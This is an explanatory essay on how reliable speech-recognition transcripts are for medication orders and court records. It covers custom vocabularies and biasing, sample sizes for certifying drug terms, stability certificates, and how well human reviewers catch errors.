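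The argument for a list is that errors in a small share of the words can cause most of the harm. Medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words in Behling's mock consultations, so a hospital could concentrate its testing on them. Recognisers also tend to do worse on such words. *KeyASRBench* (Wei and Zhao, 2026) tested seven systems on names, products and technical terms in Chinese and English. Overall error rates ranged from 5.3% to 12.9%, but the systems got between 13.6% and 33.8% of the selected terms wrong. The range was similar, at 10.7% to 27.3%, for clips chosen without reference to any model's output.

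### What a custom vocabulary does

Many vendors offer a "custom vocabulary", a list of words supplied by the customer that the software makes more likely to appear in the transcript. Researchers call this biasing, and it does not guarantee that the listed words will be transcribed correctly. Google Cloud's *Introduction to model adaptation* uses a recording of someone saying "ionity" and "fionity". The recogniser wrote "I own a day" and "Fiona tea", but got both words right once they were on the list. If this feature times out, the customer gets the transcript that the recogniser would have produced without the list.

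In its simplest form, biasing multiplies the score of every listed word. Suppose a doctor says "hydralazine" and the recogniser gives "hydroxyzine" a score of 0.6 and "hydralazine" 0.3. If only "hydralazine" is on the list and the boost triples its score, it wins with

3 × 0.3 = 0.9

But if the doctor had said "hydroxyzine" and the scores had been the same, the boost would have made the recogniser write the wrong drug. Listing both names doesn't help, because "hydroxyzine" then scores higher every time, at 1.8 against 0.9. Gladia's *How to handle domain-specific jargon (medical, legal, technical)* gives the example of a recogniser writing "Lizzie No Pryor" for lisinopril. Biasing can prevent that kind of error, but equal boosts can't separate two listed drugs that sound alike.

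Gladia, a transcription vendor, also lets customers enter pronunciations. Its sample list gives "rebellious" as a pronunciation of the diabetes drug Rybelsus. With that setting, the software could write "Rybelsus" when a parent describes a teenager as rebellious.

Other systems are trained to use a list. AWS converts the terms into vectors, which raise the terms' probability during the search for the best transcript. *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) describes two such systems built on Whisper. One has extra layers that pick out the most relevant list entry at each step, or none. The other turns each listed phrase into a new item that the decoder can output in a single step. On YouTube recordings, the second system cut the error rate on rare words from 48.1% to 5.7% when the list held only the rare words in each utterance, and errors on other words barely changed.

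A realistic list also contains words that nobody says in a given recording. With 50 terms on the list, the small Thai recogniser in *Typhoon ASR Edge* (2026) got 87.8% of the spoken terms right, up from 32.7%. Microsoft's Azure service improved much less on the same test, from 45.3% to 56.4%.

### Listed words that nobody said

Google Cloud warns that stronger boosting can put words into a transcript that don't occur in the audio. *Typhoon ASR Edge* reports a false insertion rate of 0.03% per utterance for each unspoken term on the list, which comes to 0.015 false insertions per utterance with 50 such terms. A consultation with 200 utterances would then have about three false insertions.

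Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Earnings-22*, tested six systems on company earnings calls. Every system transcribed more names correctly when given a list of them, but some of the new errors were worse than the old ones. Without a list, one system transcribed "good morning Johan" as "good morning Yoran". With both Johan and Julien on the list, it wrote "good morning Julien". A reader might question "Yoran" but would be less likely to question "Julien", the name of a real person on the same call. In another clip, Whisper repeated the company name "Sify" many times where it was spoken once, and dropped the sentence before it. When given three names from an English call, OpenAI's commercial service returned the transcript in Swedish.

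Misspellings can be useful because they prompt questions. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who phoned a pharmacy with an order for "Viscerol". The pharmacy asked about it and found that the order was for Vistaril. Software that favours real drug names would be less likely to print "Viscerol", but it could print the name of the wrong drug instead.

Longer lists can also damage the rest of the transcript. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), lengthening the list in a model's prompt from 100 words to 500 raised the overall word error rate on clean audiobook recordings from 2.4% to 6.0%. The damage depends on the system and the list. In *LaSR* (2026), a list of 1,000 terms improved both overall accuracy and accuracy on the terms, but a list of 2,000 raised the overall error rate from 6.3% to 9.3%. Developers can first have software pick a few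 likely terms from a very large list. *Contextual Biasing for LLM-Based ASR with Hotword Retrieval and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this on medical speech and cut the keyword error rate from 23.3% to about 16%, which is still far too high for prescriptions.

Good results with short word lists may not carry over to a clinic. One method in *BaLEEN* (2026) helped only when the list held just the words in the recording, which no clinic can know beforehand. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested two systems on 10.6 hours of old oral-history interviews and found that a prompt with names, biographies and local terms made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. Both systems did slightly better on complete listed phrases, but one did worse on words outside the list. Transcribing the same audio again changed the results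 more than the prompt did, so a term that passes a test once may fail on the next run.

A certificate for a product that uses biasing has to specify the list and the boost settings. For models that take the list in a prompt, it also has to specify the order, since Huber and Waibel found that words near the start of the prompt were recognized better.

### Choosing the words

Hospitals already have a good starting point for drugs in the *List of Confused Drug Names* (2024), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the United States. It pairs hydralazine with hydroxyzine, hydrochlorothiazide and the opioid hydromorphone. Many of its pairs come from reported mix-ups, including some between names that only look alike. Recognisers also make mistakes that a nurse wouldn't. In *How accurate are AI transcripts for technical or medical terms?*, a post for the speech recognition company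 AssemblyAI, Foster (2026) warns that a model trained on everyday speech may transcribe "metoprolol" as "metropolis". Developers should therefore add each recogniser's own frequent errors to the official pairs.

They can also search for likely confusions before any occur. FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) describes software that scores how similar two names look and sound. The FDA considers pairs that score 70% or more highly similar and those that score 55% to 69% moderately similar. It uses the scores to screen new brand names, but a developer could use them to find similar names for every drug on a list.

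ISMP's *Adopt Strategies to Manage Look-Alike and/or Sound-Alike Medication Name Mix-Ups* advises hospitals to cut the long list of easily confused drug names to a manageable one based on their own errors. It also recommends including each drug's purpose in the order. Hydralazine treats high blood pressure and hydroxyzine treats itching, so a pharmacist who sees hydroxyzine ordered "for blood pressure" has reason to suspect the wrong drug.

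For numbers, the obvious candidates for a certified vocabulary are the seven easily confused pairs from thirteen and thirty to nineteen and ninety. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from a US council on medication errors, advises prescribers to say "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams". Software could flag any order in which the two don't match. The vocabulary also needs units and the word "point". Certifying "twenty" and "five" separately doesn't guarantee that "twenty-five" will be transcribed as 25.

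Negations include "no", "not", "never", "without" and contractions such as "didn't". There are few of them, but each test has to check where the word appears as well as whether it appears.

Courts don't seem to have an official counterpart to ISMP's list. They could start with "guilty" and "not guilty", "sustained" and "overruled", and "with prejudice" and "without prejudice", which determine whether someone can refile a dismissed claim. Such a list would protect a judge's orders better than a witness's answers. The error in *U.S. v. Smith* replaced "do" with "but", and neither word would appear on a list of legal terms.

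### What each entry has to guarantee

A low miss rate can mislead a pharmacist. Suppose doctors say "hydroxyzine" 1,000 times and "hydralazine" 100 times, and the recogniser confuses them 1% of the time in each direction. The transcripts contain 99 correct instances of "hydralazine" and 10 that should be "hydroxyzine". About 9% of the printed instances are therefore wrong, even though the recogniser got each drug right 99% of the time. An entry needs separate limits for misses, false insertions and each named rival. It could look like this, with invented figures:

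| Part of the entry | Example for "hydralazine" |
|---|---|
| Misses | When a speaker says the word, the transcript lacks it in that place less than 1% of the time |
| False insertions | The word appears without anyone saying it, or a listed rival, less than once in 1,000 hours of speech |
| Named rivals | Less than 0.1% of spoken instances of "hydroxyzine", "hydrochlorothiazide" or "hydromorphone" become "hydralazine" |
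| Speakers | Doctors and nurses at British hospitals, including people whose first language isn't English |
| Recording conditions | Dictation into a headset in an office, not conversation on a ward |
| Scoring | Capitals don't matter, but any other spelling counts as a miss |
| Product | One version of the recogniser, with one list and one set of boost settings |

The limit for speakers can hide large differences between groups. AWS reports a word error rate of 0.9% for native English speakers and 4.8% for non-native speakers on one set of read speech.

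Scoring rules matter for names with several words. Behling counts "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" as a complete miss, although half the words are right. This rule is appropriate for prescriptions because the two insulins act at very different speeds.

### The cost of testing each term

To show that a recogniser misses one term less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 recordings without a miss. This is the calculation behind the 3/n rule. A term with a true miss rate of 1% would have a 0.99^299 = 4.95% chance of passing. Testing 500 terms this way takes

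500 × 299 = 149,500 recordings

Certifying the list means testing 500 separate claims, one for each term. If the recogniser missed every term exactly 1% of the time, about 25 of the 500 would pass by luck. For 95% confidence in the whole list, each term can have at most a 0.05/500 = 0.0001 chance of passing wrongly. That takes 917 recordings per term, or 458,500 in all.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Recordings per term | Total recordings |
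|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate over 500 terms is under 1% | Less than one | 299 |
| Each of 500 terms is under 1%, as separate claims | 299 | 149,500 |
| All of 50 terms are under 1% | 688 | 34,400 |
| All of 500 terms are under 1% | 917 | 458,500 |
| All of 500 terms are under 0.1% | 9,206 | 4,603,000 |
| All 19,373 of Behling's entries are under 1% | 1,281 | About 25 million |

The first row requires little testing because it allows some terms to fail completely. A recogniser could miss four of the 500 drugs every time and still have an average miss rate of 0.8%.

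For each term, every recording should come from a different speaker. The same speakers can read all the terms, because the joint calculation adds up the risks without assuming that terms fail independently. So 917 people could each read 500 terms, which would take each person about 42 minutes at five seconds per term. The result would apply only to the conditions in which they read, so separate guarantees for offices, telephone lines and wards would need three sets of recordings.

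Even a good recogniser will fail the test on many terms. If the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, each term has a 40% chance of getting through 917 recordings without a miss, so about 200 of the 500 terms would pass. The developer can publish those 200 as the certified vocabulary, because the calculation already allowed for testing all 500. It would be dishonest to claim that the test covered only those 200.

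Testing for false insertions requires recordings of ordinary speech in which people rarely use the listed words. Showing that "hydralazine" wrongly appears less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of audio with no false insertion of the word. Showing this jointly for 500 terms takes about 9,200 hours with no false insertion of any of them. Testers can use the same audio for every term, and checkers need to listen only where a listed term appears in the transcript.

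A speech recognition system that passes its test with miss rates just under 1% per term could still make errors in almost 3% of orders that contain a drug, a dose and a frequency, because it can miss any of the three. For a small hospital, testing 50 high-risk terms to a stricter standard may be a better use of money than covering 500.

### Synthetic speech

Text-to-speech software could produce 458,500 recordings far more cheaply than 917 people could, but 299 recordings in one synthetic voice aren't equivalent to recordings of 299 speakers. If the voice reads "hydralazine" the same way every time, the later recordings add almost nothing. Varying the speed and adding noise helps, but doesn't reproduce the way a tired doctor slurs the middle of the word.

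Pronunciation is a bigger problem for unfamiliar names. Someone has to tell the software how to pronounce a new drug, while real doctors may each guess differently. Gladia lists "rebellious" and "rebesses" as pronunciations of Rybelsus, and a test that used only the manufacturer's pronunciation would miss both. AWS treats synthetic speech as an unsupported use of its recogniser and hasn't evaluated the recogniser's accuracy on it.

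Synthetic speech is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. The FDA interprets its own small tests, in which staff respond to proposed drug names, in a similar way. It treats an error as a sign that errors will happen in real use, but doesn't treat the absence of errors as conclusive. A developer could use synthetic recordings to find the terms that fail most often, fix or drop them, and then pay real speakers to test the rest.

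### New drugs, names and everyday words

A new drug has no entry in the certified vocabulary, and biasing the system towards listed words can make the drug's name harder to recognise. When Huber and Waibel gave one of their systems a list of 250 words that left out the relevant rare ones, it got 29.0% of the rare words in earnings calls wrong, compared with 18.7% without a list. A doctor who prescribes a newly approved drug could therefore get a worse transcript than if the hospital had used no list.

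Adding the drug to the list also takes work. The developer needs recordings of the new name. If the product uses biasing, the addition can also change how often the recogniser gets similar names right, so the developer has to test those again. If the certified vocabulary is only a record of test results and the recogniser doesn't use it, the old results still hold. ISMP recommends checking the names of new products for possible confusions before a hospital stocks them, which would be a sensible time to test the recogniser as well.

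Missing terms are also easy to overlook. Behling checked the medical list against a separate file of drugs in British Columbia and found that it covered 78.6% of the words in their generic names. Most of the missing words came from the names of discontinued drugs, inactive ingredients and herbal products, but some came from older antibiotics. An error in an unlisted term doesn't affect the medical score.

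Foster proposes giving the recogniser the patient's records instead of a fixed list. In an internal AssemblyAI test, adding the note from a previous visit cut missed medical terms by 31%. The records can help with drugs that nobody thought to list, but they also contain old prescriptions. If a doctor replaces hydroxyzine with hydralazine, the records could bias the recogniser towards hydroxyzine, the drug the patient should stop taking.

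Personal names are harder to certify, because nobody can collect hundreds of recordings of each witness's name. A court could bias the recogniser towards the names in a case, but the recogniser might then replace Johan with Julien. The court could also have people spell names with a phonetic alphabet, as ISMP recommends for drug names in spoken orders. The alphabet's 26 code words would make a practical certified vocabulary, and they can spell any name written in ordinary letters. The miss rate for each code word would have to be well below 1%, though, because missing any one of the eight words in an eight-letter name would make the spelling wrong.

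A certified vocabulary misses errors in everyday words that aren't on its list. In the noisy consultations described earlier, "two hours" of pain became "two days", and "flights" of stairs became "steps". A hospital could add these words, but the list would soon include much of the language. Behling's list already has 49 single-word entries that are also common English words, such as "fall", and matching can't distinguish the injury from the season. For testimony, a limit on critical errors in all sentences makes more sense, because it doesn't depend on a list.

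Finally, a transcript can get every listed word right but put the words in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor on a ward round says that Mrs Hall needs hydralazine and Mr Hill needs hydroxyzine, and the transcript swaps the surnames. Each patient then gets the other's drug, even though both drug names pass the vocabulary check. Foster gives the example of "I stopped taking the lisinopril", which means something different if the software attributes it to the doctor instead of the patient.

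NCC MERP says a spoken order should contain the patient's name and details such as the drug, strength, dose, frequency and route. A developer could test whole orders and count each as a success only if all these details are right and belong together. If it tested 299 orders and found no errors, the developer could claim that fewer than 1% of such orders are wrong on average, but could no longer guarantee an error rate for each drug.

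### Systems that allow only listed words

Some voice command systems can output only phrases from a fixed list, such as "call home" in a car. If "hydromorphone" isn't on the list, the system can't print it, whatever the speaker says. A custom vocabulary only makes the listed words more likely, so the system can still print words that aren't on the list. Google Cloud lets customers describe permitted patterns, for instance a title, a name and an address, but this too only makes matching words more likely.

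The drawback is that a closed system has to match everything it receives to one of its commands unless it also has a "none of these" option. Suppose a system for ordering hydralazine accepts only 10, 25, 50 and 100 milligrams. If a doctor says "fifteen", it may print "fifty", which looks normal. The developer has to measure how often the system rejects unlisted words as well as how often it gets the listed ones right.

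Medication orders could work this way, with the patient chosen from the ward's current list and the drug from the hospital's stock. The nurse or pharmacist would still need to read the order back, as NCC MERP recommends. Testimony couldn't work this way, because a court can't restrict what a witness says. A plea is better suited, since the law allows only a few answers. But if a defendant said "guilty, I suppose", a system that offered only "guilty" and "not guilty" would record a plain guilty plea, while a judge would probably ask what the defendant meant.

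## Whether a certificate justifies relying on a transcript

Suppose a pharmacist receives the sentence "Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies" with a stability certificate attached. The pharmacist can act on it straight away or play the recording first. The case for acting on it goes like this:

1. The sentence is certified stable, so small changes to the sound wouldn't have changed it.
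2. Stable sentences are usually correct.
3. The pharmacist can therefore rely on this sentence with less checking.

Line 2 is a claim about how recognisers behave, and no proof of stability can establish it. Line 3 also needs the unstated premise that errors in stable sentences are rare and mild enough to leave unchecked.

### What the certificate establishes

Even line 1 comes with conditions. The hospital has to use the certified system, and a small share of the certificates may be false.

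The certificate also covers only changes below a certain total size, and some harmless changes are much larger. Starting a recording one sample later, a delay of 1/16,000 of a second, makes no audible difference. But it changes a ten-second, 500-hertz tone with an average amplitude of 0.1 by a total of about 8, roughly 340 times the radius of 0.023 in the earlier example. The recogniser would almost certainly produce the same text, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. *Position* gives the similar example of rotating or shifting an image.

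The main objection is that researchers usually describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered to make the model give a wrong answer. This assumes that the model's current answer is right, which a hospital can't know. The radius guarantees only a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different output. Either output could be right, or both could be wrong, and the certificate would be the same in all three cases.

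Their simplest example is a model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, with a probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.01, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of

0.67 × 0.01 = 0.0067

A "recogniser" that printed "no known allergies" for every recording, including silence, would therefore get a valid certificate every time.

### A recogniser that always hears "hydroxyzine"

Suppose the doctor says "hydralazine", but the recogniser writes "hydroxyzine" in 99.9% of the noisy runs and the right drug in the rest. With σ = 0.01, "hydroxyzine" gets a radius of 0.031, which is larger than the 0.023 for a word that appears in 99% of runs. The only other output is the right drug, so the sound would have to change by at least the radius before the recogniser got the drug right, and a larger radius means that the error persists under larger changes.

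Someone could also have altered the recording before the software certified it. If the alteration makes "hydroxyzine" come out in most of the noisy runs, the software certifies the wrong drug. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to the point where the output changes, but *Position* describes this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support.

A certificate can still settle one narrow question about tampering. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius of the recording that the court has, the original recording also lies within that radius. The system would then have produced the same text from the original, so the tampering made no difference to the transcript. This doesn't help with larger changes. Silencing a quarter-second "no" with an average amplitude of 0.1 is a change of

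0.1 × √4,000 ≈ 6.3

or about 275 times the radius of 0.023.

Publishing certificates may help an attacker, because they show how large a change has to be before it can succeed. Cullen, Montague and their co-authors therefore recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. Restricting access would be hard in litigation, where both sides would expect to see any certificate that supported a transcript.

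*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses and argues that certificates end the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences. *Position* accepts that partial protection is better than none, but predicts that users who believe they have a "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards. The two views are largely compatible, since a court could reasonably reject a recogniser whose output changes under inaudible noise, while one that passes this test can still transcribe the wrong drug name.

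Cullen and colleagues do think a missing certificate is useful. They call it the only reliable information current methods give people to act on. A reviewer could use it to decide where to look first.

### Is unstable output more often wrong?

Using missing certificates to decide what to review works only if wrong output tends to be less stable than correct output. The evidence suggests that wrong output is less stable, but sometimes only slightly.

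*SoundVote* (Bedmutha, Kandepuneni and Chhaglani, 2026) measured how often an audio model changed its answer when a clip was altered, using 200 clips of sounds such as coughs and laughter. The model was run on eight altered copies of each clip, with changes such as a shifted pitch or a different volume. Its answers on the copies differed from its original answer 21.4% of the time when the original was wrong and 14.6% of the time when it was right. Ranking clips by this disagreement would put a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

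The results also depended heavily on the type of change. Raising the pitch by two semitones changed 30% of the answers, while making the clips 6 decibels louder changed only 1.5%. A test that uses very gentle changes may therefore flag almost nothing.

*Pisets* reports a test in which Whisper transcribed seven Russian lectures and then stretched versions of the same audio. Disagreement between the two transcripts was no better at finding errors than Whisper's own scores, which need only one run. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught 35% of the wrong words, so the marked words were wrong seven times as often as the average word. But the other 95% contained 65% of the errors, and their error rate was only about a third below average. These figures don't count words that Whisper left out.

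Errors that the recogniser makes consistently are the hardest to find this way. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tested an error detector based on how widely a recogniser spreads its probability over possible outputs. The detector failed on clean recordings when the recogniser was "confidently wrong". A detector trained on known errors did better, which suggests that software can learn to recognise some of these mistakes from other signs.

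A second recogniser can also help because it may not make the same mistakes. Lathouwers and colleagues tested this with Dutch children reading a set text aloud. When they kept only the utterances for which the original Whisper's output matched the text, 19.3% of the transcripts were still wrong, perhaps because Whisper had written the expected words when a child misread them. When they also required a match from a version of Whisper retrained on other speech, this fell to 1.7%. Most of the improvement came from the retrained version, which reached 2.8% by itself.

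Cullen and colleagues' more encouraging results, described earlier, came from recordings of people reading aloud. Nobody seems to have measured how often certified sentences are wrong in consultations or testimony, so line 2 of the argument remains untested for medical and legal transcription.

### A thousand sentences

The following example is hypothetical. A recogniser transcribes 1,000 sentences and gets 50 wrong. The software certifies 900 sentences, of which 20 are wrong. The other 100 therefore contain 30 errors. A reviewer who checks those 100 against the recording and catches every error leaves

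20/900 = 2.2%

of the certified sentences wrong.

The table compares this with checking 100 random sentences and with what the two weaker signals above would achieve if they worked equally well on sentences. It assumes the reviewer catches every error in the sentences checked.

| How the software picks sentences to check | Sentences checked | Errors found | Error rate in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
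| Missing certificates, as in the example | 100 | 30 | 2.2% |
| At random | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| A signal as strong as the scores on the Russian lectures | 50 | about 18 | 3.4% |
| A signal as strong as disagreement about coughs and laughter | 149 | 11 | 4.6% |

The certificates in the example work well for choosing which sentences to review. The reviewer finds an error in about one of every three uncertified sentences, compared with one in 20 sentences picked at random and one in 45 certified ones. But the certificates help less in deciding whether to trust a particular sentence, because a certificate raises the chance that the sentence is right only from 95% to 97.8%. With a signal as weak as the one in the last row, that chance would hardly change.

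The 2.2% also depends on the speaker. Suppose the recogniser gets 200 of another patient's 1,000 sentences wrong, and the test still certifies 40% of the wrong sentences and 93% of the right ones. The test then certifies about 820 sentences, of which 80, or nearly 10%, are wrong, although the certificates look the same as those for the first patient.

An error rate of 2.2% may be acceptable for searching long hearings, but it would be alarming for medication orders. Stable errors might also be more dangerous than the average error if most of them result in fluent text.

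### How many errors reviewers catch

Whether it is safe to skip certified sentences also depends on how many errors a full review would catch. If a reviewer checks all 1,000 sentences in the example but catches only half of the errors, 25 remain. Checking only the 100 uncertified sentences leaves 20 errors if the reviewer catches every error in them, but 26 if the reviewer catches 80%. If a full review would catch more than 60% of all the errors, skipping the certified sentences always leaves more errors, because those sentences contain 40% of the total.

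Some reviewers do much better than that. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from two American healthcare organisations through each stage of review. The recogniser's drafts had 468 clinically significant errors. Professional transcriptionists reduced these by 91%, to 41, and the doctors' review before signing reduced them to 21. The recogniser is now long out of date, but people probably haven't become much better at proofreading since.

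One of the 21 errors was in an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had dictated a dose every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed, but the recogniser dropped those letters and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored them. The signed note therefore prescribed a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. Dropped words made up 34.7% of all errors in the first drafts and 40.5% in the signed notes, which suggests that reviewers miss them more often than other errors. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives the likely reason, which is that a reader has to notice something that isn't there.

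Doctors who review AI drafts without a transcriptionist's help may catch far fewer errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these four, and only one dealt with them all, but 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. According to the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. These were replies rather than transcripts, so the doctors couldn't compare them with a conversation they remembered.

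Doctors seem better at catching an AI's errors when it invents something they know didn't happen. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the description, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

There is less evidence about ambient scribes in everyday use. In the 31-physician pilot described earlier, doctors signed nearly 15% of the notes without edits (Medical Economics, 2026). Some of these notes may have needed no edits, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors skipped the check. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) conclude in *From authoring to editing* that published studies of scribes don't show whether clinicians catch the errors.

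No comparable study of lawyers or court reporters seems to exist. In the closest study, Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 people to correct transcripts. The participants removed just under half of the errors.

On these figures, a hospital that employs transcriptionists would probably lose accuracy by letting them skip certified sentences. A busy doctor who catches only a third of the errors might do better by concentrating on the uncertified sentences, but only by catching more than 56% of the errors in them. It is safer to keep the ordinary review of the whole transcript and add a second, slower check of the uncertified sentences. That reduces errors as long as the certificates don't make reviewers less careful in the ordinary review.

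### Do labels make people check less?

In the correction test by Kuhn and colleagues, highlighting doubtful words seems to have affected where people looked. When the software highlighted about 4% of the words, the odds that a participant edited an error were 2.64 times as high if the error was highlighted. But highlighting barely changed the share of errors participants removed overall. They may have paid less attention to the other errors, or the highlighted ones may have been easier to spot anyway. When the software highlighted 13% to 21% of the words, the link between highlighting and editing was no longer statistically significant. A system that withholds certificates from a fifth of a transcript could have the same problem.

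Quality labels don't always increase trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an adviser. The adviser was either a human, software with no quality label, software certified by a well-known inspection company, or software with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

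| Software adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested | Felt they understood the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance. But people who read about the proof felt they understood the software significantly better than those who saw no label, although the description didn't explain how the software worked. If a certificate has the same effect on a pharmacist, the pharmacist might feel well informed without knowing that the certificate covers only stability.

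The descriptions also included warnings. People in the certified group read that certification didn't ensure that the software worked correctly, which may have kept their trust from rising. The experiment had no version without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning affected trust.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also finds mixed evidence on whether labels increase trust, and suggests that a label can prompt either quick acceptance or closer thought. Readers may also take a label for one quality as a promise of another. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a web seal that covered a shop's business and security practices but led customers to expect better products. A reader could likewise take "certified" to mean that the words in a transcript are right.

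None of these studies tested a stability label on a transcript. A hospital could run such a test before buying the software by using a method that Raka and colleagues propose for training doctors, in which they review notes with deliberately planted errors. The hospital would put some of the errors in certified sentences and show the labels to only half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who saw the labels missed more of those errors, the difference would show how much the labels reduce error detection.

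### An honest certificate

A certificate should state what the test established in wording that remains true even if the transcribed sentence is wrong. The example certificate below uses invented details for the doctor's sentence.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Output | "Start hydralazine twenty-five milligrams three times a day, no known allergies", from 14:05 to 14:15 in recording 0412 |
| Perturbations | The system gives the same wording after any change to the waveform with a total size below 0.0128. Spread evenly, that is about 70 decibels quieter than the speech. This doesn't cover background voices, another microphone or a change of speed |
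| Confidence level | 99%. The exact sentence came out in all 44 noisy test runs. If its true share were 90% or less, it would have at most a 1% chance of doing so |
| Model version | Recogniser 4.2, drug list 17, noise level 0.01, using the most common output of repeated noisy runs. Output from any other version or settings needs a new certificate |
| Measured errors | In October, checkers compared a random sample of 900 certified sentences from this clinic with the audio and found 20 wrong (2.2%, with a 95% upper limit of 3.2%) |
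| Human check | Nobody has compared this sentence with the recording |
| Not claimed | That the doctor said these words, that the recording is complete and unaltered, or that the order is safe |

The label "certified accurate" would be false if the doctor actually said "hydroxyzine", even though every line of this certificate could still be true. The label also omits which changes the test covered and which version of the software passed it. In a legal transcript, readers could easily mistake the label for a court reporter's certificate, although no person had vouched for the words.

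Developers already use more careful wording among themselves. *X-AuT* (2026) sorts training recordings into nine tiers by how well the supplied transcript matches the output of two recognisers, and describes the tiers as measuring "transcript agreement rather than ground-truth quality". Even in the top tier, where all three texts match exactly, the texts could share a mistake.

The line about human checks needs regular updating. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials labelled "expert-verified", warns that such a label can stay in use after the checking has become careless. Checking could become careless because there is too much material or because a new version of the model makes different mistakes. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. For a transcript, the line could read "A. Shah compared the drug and dose with the audio on 4 November",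 which also shows that Shah didn't check the allergies.

Nobody will read seven rows for every sentence, so each certified sentence needs a shorter mark that links to the full certificate. "Stable wording, not checked against audio" would be accurate. Alternatively, the transcript could leave certified sentences unmarked and put a warning only on the others, such as "wording varied, play the recording". This draws attention to missing certificates, which are more useful to know about, and avoids green marks that look like approval. Readers may still assume that unmarked text is correct, so the top of the transcript should state how many unmarked sentences were wrong in the last sample checked.

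## What certificates do not cover

A transcript certificate covers the conversion of a sound file into words. Errors also arise before the file exists, and later, when other software labels the speakers, adds punctuation or turns the transcript into a note. Ordinary precautions, such as a second microphone or a spare copy of the audio, help more with most of these errors than a better certificate could.

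### Missing audio

In March 2026, the US Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals sent the record of an airman's trial back for correction for the second time, in *United States v. Marcoux*. The transcript lacked about 5 minutes and 10 seconds of the audio, pages from the victim's cross-examination were missing, and the disc that should have held a closed session played no sound. The government argued that these faults didn't justify sending the record back again, but the court disagreed. Even if software had certified every word in that transcript, part of the cross-examination would still have been missing.

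*United States v. Her*, an Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals order from the same day, involved a missing audio file from a closed session, but the court reporter still had a copy. An August order by the same court (2026) quotes the rule that a substantial omission raises a presumption of prejudice to the defendant, which the government has to rebut.

Fox 13's *Lost audio recording prompts new trial* reports that Utah's appeals court called for a new trial of a man convicted in 2020 because court staff had lost the audio of the original proceedings. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *America's courts are losing the record* describes a failure by a human stenographer, who typed "blah blah blah" and "untranscribable" in place of what people said at a New York trial. Court staff reconstructed the trial from testimony, documents and the judge's notes. The state's highest court accepted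 the reconstruction in May 2026, nearly nine years after the sentencing.

The obvious remedy is to keep the audio in two places and in a common format, and to play some of it back before everyone leaves. Software can also compare the length of the recording with the stretches the transcript covers. That check would have flagged the eleven seconds of speech the recogniser skipped in Harrington and colleagues' test. It would also flag every long silence, so someone has to listen to the gaps. Each extra copy of a consultation or closed hearing could also leak.

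### Distant microphones and echoing rooms

Certified radii cover tiny changes to the sound, and most of the changes a room makes to speech are far larger. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers under 114 simulated distortions, along with real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. The simulated distortions include added noise, echo, the acoustics of real rooms, filtering, and changes of speed or pitch.

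The ten-second recording used in earlier examples has an average amplitude of 0.1, so its total size is 0.1 × √160,000 = 40, and its certified radius was 0.023. The faintest background noise in the benchmark is 40 decibels quieter than the speech, which makes it a total change of

40/100 = 0.4

or 17 times the radius. Turning the volume up by 1% is a change of the same size. An echo at half the volume of the speech is a change of about 20, or 870 times the radius.

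The table shows results for Whisper large-v2 and Canary, an Nvidia recogniser that topped the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time. The scores measure how much the word error rate rose, adjusted for how badly each condition harmed the sound quality. They are useful for comparing conditions but aren't percentages.

| Condition | Whisper | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Background noise | 3.1 | 4.4 |
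| Changed speed or pitch, and other effects | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| Echo and room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Filtering and other audio processing | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| Meetings and dinner parties, close microphone | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Meetings and dinner parties, distant microphone | 40.9 | 45.7 |

The two recognisers were about equally good with white noise, but Canary's score for echo and room acoustics was more than three times as bad as the other's. A buyer who tested them only with added noise would have missed this difference. Both did much worse on real conversation than in any of the simulated conditions.

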